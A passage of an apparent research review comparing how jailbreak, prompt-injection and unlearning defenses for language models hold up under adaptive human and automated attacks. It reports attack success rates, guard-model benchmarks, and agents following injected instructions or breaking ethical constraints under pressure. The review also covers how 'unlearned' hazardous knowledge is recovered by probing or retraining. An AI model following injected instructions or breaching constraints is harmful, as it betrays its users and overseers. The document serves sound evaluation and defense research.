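The two combinations have almost the same average reduction, but no attack reaches more than two of 200 goals against the four-guard system, while ReNeLLM reaches 43 against the two-guard system. The average doesn't show this difference because every attack counts equally, however weak it was without a defense. DSN reached only four goals with no defense. The four-guard system cut that to one, a reduction of only 75%, which lowers its average by five points.

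The two-guard system refuses fewer harmless prompts but loses more usefulness, and the same happened on Gemini. A paper that reported only one of these measures could make either combination look like the one with the smaller drawback.

### When two grids disagree

The two studies overlap in a few places, so a reader can check one against the other. Both tested in-context defense, which puts examples of refusals in the prompt, against ReNeLLM on Vicuna 7B. Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 47% without the defense and 5% with it. Luo and Han report 59.75% without it and 63% with it, for single runs that try 20 rewrites of each request. The defense has the second-lowest mean ASR of the 29 defenses in Chen and colleagues' study but barely works in Luo and Han's.

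The teams used different requests and judges, and may also have used different numbers of responses per goal. Luo and Han used ten refusal examples where the designers of the defense used one or two, which should make the defense stronger. Nobody has varied these details one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. Each team's comparison between defenses may be fair, but a result from one team's grid cannot safely be used to fill a blank in the other's.

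Prompt Guard raises the same problem. LAA and Adaptive come from the same original paper, but LAA reached 69% of goals against Prompt Guard in the first study, while Prompt Guard 2 stopped Adaptive completely in the second. Here there is a more likely explanation, which is that the studies used different releases of the classifier, since the first study cites the older one.

Chen and colleagues' results tables contain no figures for usefulness or over-refusal, and those figures might well change the ranking. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, tested 16 defenses with Llama 3.1 8B on the harmless XSTest prompts. The undefended model refused 8% of them. In-context defense refused 7.2%, while Prompt Guard and a defense listed as Robust Aligned, apparently RA-LLM, each refused 100%.

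An over-refusal rate from one study can't be used to complete a row from another, and neither can an ASR. Taken at face value, the combined results would make two of the strongest defenses in the 29-defense grid useless and move in-context defense ahead of them. But the two teams probably ran different versions or settings, because a filter set to refuse every XSTest prompt would probably not have let LAA through on 69% of requests. Luo and Han's two-guard system, which includes Prompt Guard 2, refused only 1.2% of the same XSTest prompts.

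### A defense tried on two models

Even a study that sets out to be systematic may test its defenses on far fewer models and prompts than its attacks. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, attacked seven open models with 250 prompts each, but tested their four defenses on only two of those models, with 20 prompts per model.

The most consistent defense was self-reminder, a system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests however the user frames them. It cut successful attacks from ten to two on Mistral 7B and from nine to one on Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrasing the user's prompt worked equally well on Llama, but on Mistral successful attacks rose from ten to twelve. Niloy and Rahaman warn that a difference of two prompts is too small to mean much. They also say they cannot establish whether self-reminder works on other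 families of models, because they tested only two.

The team picked those two models for their high ASRs. A rule-based judge had given Llama 3.1 8B the highest ASR of the seven models, 40.8%, but at least 49 of the 102 successes it counted were refusals, which it missed because they contained curly apostrophes. Under a second judge, a language model that reads the responses, the ASR was 18.4%, the second lowest of the seven. The defense experiment used only the rule-based judge, and the researchers call the experiment's results provisional.

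Self-reminder does less well in larger grids. It ranks 11th of 29 by mean ASR in Chen and colleagues' results, and Luo and Han found an average reduction of only 18%. Niloy and Rahaman did not measure refusals of harmless requests under self-reminder. *SoK* reports that self-reminder raised over-refusal from 8% to 22% on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the paper's two models.

### Ten guard models on old and new prompts

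A full grid can also mislead if its tests are too familiar. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) gave ten guard models the same 1,445 prompts and checked whether each model blocked the harmful ones and allowed the rest. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, with 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. On the new prompts, it ranked fifth of the nine models for which Young gives separate figures. LlamaGuard 3 1B, which ranked sixth of ten overall, ranked first on the new prompts.

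One possible cause is contamination, meaning that a model saw test prompts, or close copies, during training. Young raises this possibility but says the data can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder, and they differ from public prompts, which often ask for something openly harmful, such as a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. Many of the new ones sound like ordinary business or research requests. In one, the writer claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database.

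Part of the reported drop occurs simply because fewer of the new prompts are harmless, 7% compared with about 38% of the public ones. A guard that allows almost everything therefore loses accuracy on the new set even if it catches harmful prompts equally well in both. A guard that blocked everything would score 93% on the new set.

The published totals are detailed enough to separate out the harmful prompts. The table gives ranges because we don't know how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model got right.

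| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard 3 8B's 26-point drop almost disappears when only harmful prompts are counted, because it catches about a fifth of them in either set. Its higher score on the public set comes from the harmless prompts it correctly allows. Qwen3Guard's drop remains, so the mix of harmful and harmless prompts cannot explain it.

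The stable results of Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard 3 1B are weak evidence that the new prompts are no harder, and therefore weak evidence of contamination in Qwen3Guard. Both guards give a wrong or unreadable verdict on more than a third of harmless prompts, and a guard that blocked half of all prompts at random would show no drop however hard the new prompts were. Granite Guardian also wrote a substantive answer instead of a verdict in 11% of its responses. Young suggests judging guards mainly by how well they generalize, but a small drop does not make a guard good if it performed poorly to begin with.

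Other results suggest that difficulty matters a lot. Across all ten guards, 8% to 24% of harmful prompts from JailbreakBench got through, depending on the category. For two collections of older jailbreaks, the figures were 45% and 46%. All of these datasets were public, so public availability alone can't explain the difference.

Testing the guards on new prompts that are as blunt as the public ones would better separate the two explanations. If Qwen3Guard still caught about 90% of them, contamination would look unlikely. If it missed many that other guards caught, the case for contamination would be much stronger. The current results are good evidence that Qwen3Guard's public score doesn't carry over to disguised requests, but weak evidence about why.

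The template used to word a guard's instructions can also affect its accuracy. Young found that ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven templates, enough to move it between fourth and eighth place if the other guards' scores stayed the same. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point across the same templates.

### Twelve models on four agent benchmarks

Li and colleagues asked whether different safety benchmarks rank AI models in the same order. They took 12 models and four of the 40 agent benchmarks they had reviewed:

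- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that its user requests. The team used 50 tasks.
- AgentDojo tests prompt injection. The team used 50 samples in each of five simulated workspaces, such as a bank or a travel agency.
- InjecAgent also tests prompt injection. The team used 50 cases.
- ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target. It has 40 scenarios, each with two kinds of pressure.

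Higher rates in the table are less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 55% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 12% | 89% | 0% | 35% |
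| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 97% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16% | 76% | 0% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | | 92% | 42% | 16% |

To measure agreement, the team used Kendall's *W*. Suppose *m* benchmarks each rank *n* models from safest to least safe. Add up each model's ranks to get its total *R<sub>i</sub>*, and let *R̄* be the average total. Without ties,

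$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

If every benchmark puts the models in the same order, the safest model ranks first on all of them and the least safe ranks last. The rank totals are then as spread out as they can be, and *W* is 1. *W* is 0 when high ranks on some benchmarks cancel out low ranks on others, so that every model has the same total. Random rankings give an average *W* of 1/*m*, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks.

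Li and colleagues report a *W* of 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the 11 models that completed all four benchmarks. Random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. The exact value is uncertain, because the rounded rates in the table give a *W* of about 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties. None of these values is evidence of agreement, since *W* would have to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level.

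The paper concludes that different benchmarks can lead to contradictory judgments about safety. For example, Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the 11 models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

### Different risks and real disagreements

These results do not contradict each other if the benchmarks measure different things. An agent that does almost anything its user asks but ignores instructions hidden in a web page would do badly on AgentHarm and well on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues say that the low *W* is consistent with independent dimensions of safety, which is a better interpretation than contradiction.

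Two tests disagree only if they measure the same property and give incompatible results. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are the only pair here that test the same risk. InjecAgent can hardly rank these models, because ten of the 11 scored exactly zero and Grok's 2% is a single success in 50. The team had already switched to the benchmark's harder setting because the ordinary one gave near-zero rates for most models.

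The other rankings also include many close or tied results. Three models scored 100% on AgentDojo. On AgentHarm, eight of the 11 models carried out between two and six of the 50 tasks, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily. Random ordering among models with nearly equal scores lowers *W* even if two benchmarks measure the same thing.

The rates are harder to reconcile than the ranks. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed every injected instruction on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues suggest that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, but then the rates on InjecAgent should also be high. AgentDojo's attacks may be stronger, or its tasks may give an agent more reason to act on what it reads.

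The AgentDojo column could also be reversed. The team calculated ASR as one minus the benchmark's security score, which would give the opposite of ASR if that score counted successful attacks. There is no direct evidence of this mistake, but reversing that column alone raises *W* to about 0.45, or 0.56 with the correction for ties, and the corrected value is significant (p ≈ 0.01). The team did check that four of the five workspaces ranked the models similarly, but this doesn't rule out the mistake because the rankings would agree whichever way the column ran.

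The conflicting results for in-context defense are a clearer case of real disagreement, because both teams tested the same defense against the same attack on the same model. To look for similar conflicts between agent benchmarks, researchers would have to run the same models on several prompt-injection benchmarks that are hard enough to show differences between the models, then do the same for every other risk.

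## Repeat tests of jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses

The two teams that got conflicting results for in-context defense ran roughly the same test. In most repeat tests in AI security, the second team instead accepts the published number and tests whether the defense also withstands a better attack.

### Reproducing a number and testing a claim

A team can reproduce a result by rerunning the original test and getting about the same number, but testing the claim behind the result requires attacking the defense as hard as the threat model allows. A defense can pass the first check and fail the second even if its designers made no mistakes in their experiment.

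Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defense for image classifiers, performed much worse when other researchers retested it with a stronger attack. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. Thermometer encoding changes the form in which the classifier receives pixel values. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, and reported that the classifier still labeled 80% of attacked images correctly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also got 80% with the designers' own attack, but accuracy fell to 30% when they used a stronger attack with the same limit on how much it could alter each image.

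Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50%, so the encoding actually lowered accuracy by about 20 points, though it had seemed to raise it by about 30. An exact replication of the original paper would still have found that the encoding helped.

### Re-tests of image-classifier defenses

Between 2017 and 2020, three papers re-tested groups of published defenses against adversarial examples.

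| Re-test | Defenses examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (2017) | 10 detectors from 7 papers | All 10 failed |
| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) | 9 defenses from one conference | 6 failed, 1 partly failed, 2 held |
| Tramèr and colleagues (2020) | 13 defenses from three conferences | All 13 failed |

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten methods for detecting and rejecting attacked images. Six worked significantly less well than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was present. The others did better on that test, but their results were little evidence of how they would perform against a better-informed attacker. One detector caught 98.5% of attacked images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but an attacker who knew about it succeeded every time and only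 had to alter the images about 10% more.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested each defense under the threat model its designers had stated, so nobody could object that they had changed the threat model. The two defenses that held both use adversarial training, and their designers had made only modest claims for them. The designers of one had run a strong attack themselves and reported only 16% accuracy under it, close to the 15% found in the re-test.

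By 2020, many designers were running adaptive attacks on their own defenses before publishing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defenses whose designers had attempted this and got past all of them. A paper that reports an "adaptive attack" may therefore have used a weak one.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, but adds that it scales poorly to large models, protects only against the kind of attack used in training, and reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.

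### Twelve defenses for language models

In a paper presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot these lessons when they moved on to language models. Most designers went back to fixed lists of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve well-known defenses, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques, to find out how much this mattered.

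Ten of the twelve defenses target prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. The team had four kinds of attack: automated search, an attacker model trained by trial and error, a gradient method, and human attackers. It tested each defense with the kinds it expected to work best, then checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the judge.

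The table's third column gives figures from the original papers or from the team's own runs of a standard static attack. The last column gives the ASR under automated adaptive attacks.

| Type of defense | Defenses | Original or static result | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | As low as 1% for the first two | Above 95%, above 95%, 98% |
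| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 0% to 28% with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90%, 94%, 71%, 90% |
| Check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Almost no missed attacks for Data Sentinel, 0% for MELON with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Data Sentinel failed every time, MELON 95% |

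Most of the twelve defenses originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the repeat tests ten had rates of about 90% or more. PIGuard had the lowest rate, at 71%. Data Sentinel has no comparable rate because its test measured how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. The model's accuracy on that task was over 80%, about the same as an undefended model's.

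With Llama 3.3 70B as the protected model, the search reached an ASR of 76% against MELON with no information about the defense and 95% with full knowledge of how it works. Secrecy helped a little, but most attacks succeeded even without that knowledge.

Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to use these numbers to rank the defenses, because they followed each original paper's test procedure where they could, and the procedures differ. StruQ's 100% comes from a test in which the attacker only has to make a model write a set phrase, while MetaSecAlign's 96% comes from one in which an agent has to take an action for the attacker, so the lower figure doesn't show that MetaSecAlign is the stronger defense.

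### Seven defenses on one benchmark

The team also ran the same search attack against seven of the defenses on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios, which makes comparing those defenses somewhat fairer. The table shows ASRs for two of the four models and the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defense.

| Defense | Gemini, static | Gemini, search | Gemini, tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
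|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. A team that tested any of these defenses on that model could truthfully have reported an ASR of 0%, whether or not the defense had any effect. The search attack succeeded on 75% of scenarios against the same undefended model, so the static attack's failure is almost no evidence that the model is secure.

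Nasr and colleagues conclude that defenses based on extra instructions do not make a model more robust. That is close to true for Gemini, but Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a drop too large to be explained by the choice of 80 scenarios. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, which may be right, but they did not test it.

Even this table is a poor basis for ranking the defenses. Each search ran once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues report high variance between runs. The Protect AI row leaves out some scenarios that the attacker could not have won. PIGuard has the lowest ASR on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, and they doubt that PIGuard would keep this advantage if tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

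Other teams have since attacked some of the same defenses. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* used AI coding assistants to attack Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defense, DRIFT, and raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) found that MetaSecAlign stopped all or nearly all fixed attacks, much as its designers had reported, but that an attacker model trained by trial and error still found attacks that worked. Tramèr also worked on the twelve-defense study, so the two teams are not fully independent. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained attackers on 13 benchmarks and also found leading prompt-injection defenses vulnerable.

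### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges combined AgentDojo scenarios with ten models and five defenses. Participants did not know whether a defense was in place, but they could watch what the agent did after each attempt, and they beat every challenge.

The team could compare people with the automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries. This comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people could try a scenario and the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

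For each defense, the competition's organizers ran the same scenario with and without it on six models, which gave 30 pairs. In 17 of the 30, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defense than without it. On one Gemini model, for example, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% when Spotlighting was on.

The defenses may not have weakened the models. The organizers paid a prize for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so people who found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. The share of successful submissions therefore depends partly on how long they kept doing this. The competition is good evidence that people can beat these defenses, but it doesn't reliably measure how much each defense slows them down.

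### People who attack over several turns

An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), also used human attackers, but let them hold a conversation with the model. It tested four defenses on Llama 3 8B, using 240 harmful goals from HarmBench. Three of the defenses had done fairly well against automated attacks that send a single message.

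Up to three experienced testers spent at most 30 minutes apiece on each goal, without seeing one another's attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if the tester, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all agreed that it was, so the attack success rates are probably conservative.

| Defense | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (Circuit Breakers) | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
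| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |

CYGNET is a closed system, and its automated results come from its designers' own paper, so they are not directly comparable with the rest. For the other three defenses, the automated attacks produced the same ranking as the human attacks but greatly underestimated every ASR. They also gave RR and LAT almost equal ASRs, although human attackers broke LAT far more often than RR, so the automated tests were little help in choosing between the two.

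The study does not show that conversation caused the difference between the human and automated results. The human attackers had more turns, but they also had human skill, they could vary the model's temperature, and up to three of them could try each goal. Some of the automated attacks, unlike the human attackers, could use the model's internals. About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn, which suggests that turns mattered. Li, Han and colleagues say their results are not a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks. They propose limiting people to a single turn, which would separate the effect of conversation from that of human skill.

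### Varying the number of rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, came closer to isolating the effect of extra rounds. Its benchmark, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The attacker sees each response and can change its approach. With the same scenarios, attackers, targets and scoring, the attack success rate was 0–1% when only the first round counted and 8.3–19.0% when all 15 rounds did.

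The target has no memory of earlier rounds, so this tests repeated attempts, not conversation. Repetition alone could explain much of the increase, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each have about a 14% chance of at least one success. A comparison with 15 fresh opening attacks on each target would show how much the attacker gains by adapting.

The choice of attacker also matters. Pooling the results of three attacker models gave up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best single attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall ASRs, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time on Claude and 7% on GPT-5.4. Model rankings were only weakly consistent across the 21 scenarios, with a Kendall's *W* of 0.21, compared with an average of about 0.05 for random rankings. A team that tested only a few scenarios could easily get a different order.

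### Which defenses researchers re-test

All twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested failed, but this doesn't mean that every published defense would. The twelve were not a random sample. The team left out "plan-then-execute" defenses such as CaMeL, in which an agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Omitting them was reasonable, since they suit a limited range of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful, but they were also the defenses most likely to withstand the attack.

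The older studies differ in how they chose defenses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took every defense accepted at one conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access, except two that came with mathematical proofs. Their result, seven failures out of nine, is therefore a real failure rate, though only for one conference in one year. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection, which also left them little room to choose. Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defenses "for illustrative and pedagogical purposes" and deny cherry-picking.

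Publication bias probably also leads the literature to overstate how often re-tests break defenses, because a team that fails to break a defense has less to write about than one that succeeds. To estimate the failure rate for language-model defenses, someone would have to draw a random sample of published defenses, attack each with the same effort, and report every result, including the defenses that held.

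None of this helps a defense that has already failed within its own threat model, however the attackers chose their target.

### Replies from the designers

Designers whose defenses failed seem to have disputed the results less often than one might expect. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, and the designers of twelve acknowledged the findings. Some designers in the 2018 study instead replied about the scope of the claim. One group said it had never meant its detector as a defense, although its paper had argued that the detector was hard to evade. Another said its defense might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how it processed images.

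The second reply is legitimate if the paper states that assumption, but it makes the claim much narrower. Outsiders also cannot test a defense that relies on a secret design without first undermining it.

### Defenses that faced adaptive attacks from the start

Some designers of newer defenses test them against adaptive attacks before publishing. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses six adaptive attacks, three of which train a new attacker for each pairing of a defense and a model. It reports that attack success rates were higher under adaptive attacks than under static ones for every type of defense it compared. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker against each version of a model, including the undefended baseline, so that all versions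 face equally well-prepared attackers.

Progent is a rare case of a defense that both its designers and outsiders have attacked adaptively. It checks each action an agent proposes against a set of rules and blocks any that the rules don't allow, rather than trying to recognize malicious text. Its designers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% under static attack, and that their adaptive attacks succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

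Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, repeated the exercise three times with a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B. The static attack had an average ASR of 25.8% without Progent and 4.2% with it. Their own adaptive attack reached 2.6%. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

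The 2.6% is less reassuring than it looks because the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. An attacker who knows the defense can always fall back on the static attack, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well. This suggests that the attack was weak, a possibility that Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge. They also work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. Their result is consistent with Progent being hard to attack, but a more determined attacker has yet to test it. They add that the evidence for similar defenses, including CaMeL, still comes mostly from static tests.

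*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a check outside the model was the most effective defense. The researchers ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine setups designed to keep secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Protecting a few known secrets is much easier than stopping harmful actions in general, so this result may not carry over to agents that send emails or move money.

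### How much effort to allow the attacker

A defense's designer could fairly object that these re-tests assume an attacker with unrealistic resources. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power and say they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break, but an operator cares about both. A service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests may never face an attacker who gets 800 tries, and a defense that makes attacks require ten times the resources could be worth having.

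Security researchers reply that making an attack slightly harder doesn't stop a motivated attacker. Cryptography also depends on limits to computing power, but breaking a good cipher would take more than any existing technology can deliver. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours offers no comparable protection. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner say that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not increase robustness.

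Designers have also misjudged which attacks are computationally feasible. One defense in the 2018 study randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers dismissed a stronger attack, which would cover more of the random choices, as "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a practical way to attack the full range of choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

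The language-model attacks often needed little effort. In the AgentDojo tests, the search attack's median number of queries before its first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defense and the model. In the study by Li, Han and colleagues, successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. These figures somewhat understate the effort a real attack would take, because the medians leave out scenarios where the search failed, and against filters the search could see how confident the filter was, which many real attackers could not. Still, someone who can practice on their own copy of a product could easily make 100 queries.

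Effort also includes the attacker's skill. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had teams of AI agents attack several models in 100 scenarios. They switched off the defenses that normally surround Google's Gemini models, and the attackers' goals were mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. The results therefore measure whether a model ignores planted instructions, not how often real attacks cause harm.

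| Attacker | Query limit | Scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Three weaker Gemini models, tested separately | 150 | All or nearly all |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 66% |

All three rows come from adaptive attacks on the same model, and a developer who reported only the first could have called the model robust. Publishing attack success rates for several budgets and attackers would settle much of the dispute over effort, because operators could use the rate for the attackers they expect and researchers could look at the worst case. The rates would still go out of date as attackers improve.

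Researchers will also struggle to rerun current attacks on future models. Kurakin and colleagues write that most teams withhold their code or their trained attackers for fear of misuse. They found only one adaptive attack on prompt-injection defenses that was open and reproducible. It succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's surrounding defenses enabled, while their own attack succeeded in 6 with a budget of 25 queries. The difference is too small to show which attack is better, and most other adaptive attacks in the literature were unavailable for comparison.

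## Repeat tests of unlearning, tamper-resistance and steering methods

Unlearning, tamper-resistance and steering methods change how the model itself works, whereas jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses try to stop hostile text. Unlearning aims to remove dangerous or private knowledge, and tamper-resistance aims to keep safeguards in place when someone retrains the model. Steering changes behavior through the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Other teams have re-tested methods of all three kinds. They could sometimes test the designers' exact modified models, because the designers of several unlearning and tamper-resistance methods had published them.

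### What an unlearning test has to establish

An unlearning method starts with a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and usually a retain set, which contains material the model should keep. A common test for dangerous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous kind, and a model without this knowledge should score about 25%.

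A score of 25% doesn't prove that the model knows nothing, because the model may have kept the knowledge and stopped expressing it. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests thirteen unlearning methods on AI agents, points out that methods that change a model's weights (its learned parameters) rely on the assumption that answers to held-out questions adequately measure what the model still knows. The re-tests mostly challenge that assumption.

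### RMU under added tests

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) trains a model so that dangerous topics scramble its activations while other topics leave them unchanged. Its designers reported that it withstood the GCG attack and attempts to read answers directly from the activations (probing). They also found that retraining could undo it, and claimed protection only against attackers without access to the weights.

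Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, ran a wider set of tests on the public RMU model. For comparison, they trained two more versions of its base model, Zephyr 7B. One used NPO (negative preference optimization), a general-purpose unlearning method that trains a model away from unwanted answers. The other was trained to refuse questions on the same topics using DPO (direct preference optimization), an ordinary form of safety training. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, except in the last row.

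| Test | No protection | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Probing | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimized prompts | | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Very brief retraining | | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Change to activations | | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Change to weights | | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.1% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

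The repeat test supported the RMU paper's claim about probing, and RMU did better on that test than either alternative. RMU did worst on the next four tests, and on one of them it scored as high as the unprotected model. Each of the three methods has the lowest WMDP score in at least one row. NPO's lead in the retraining row depends on how much retraining the attacker can do, since a longer run on unrelated material restored the knowledge in all three models.

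The optimized-prompts row is closest to the original test. The standard GCG attack had failed against RMU, but a version adapted to RMU raised accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%.

Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed full access to the model, which is outside RMU's stated threat model. By the rule that Carlini and colleagues set out, such an attack does not refute a claim about attackers who can only send prompts. It does count against the broader claim that unlearning removes knowledge, because that claim is about what the model contains, whatever access an attacker has. There is also evidence against the narrower claim. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that Li, Han and colleagues had already used hand-written jailbreaks to extract supposedly removed information from an RMU model.

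The DPO column lets readers compare unlearning with refusal training as well as with other unlearning methods. Refusal training beat RMU on four of the five recovery tests, even though researchers had promoted unlearning as the stronger safeguard. RMU's clearest advantage was that it lowered the general knowledge score by one point, while DPO lowered it by more than eight. Another team might train a better DPO model.

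### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

If a model gives dangerous answers after retraining, it may have kept the knowledge all along or learned it again from the new data. Deeb and Roger designed a test to separate these explanations. They collected facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and had the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. A model that had really lost those facts should do no better than chance. Their measure is

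$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy on the same facts after the same retraining}}$$

Deeb and Roger applied this test to RMU and two simpler methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One, gradient difference, trains the model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set. The other trains it on random wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets. These results cover only versions of the model that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material, but retraining often restored the facts even when they allowed larger losses.

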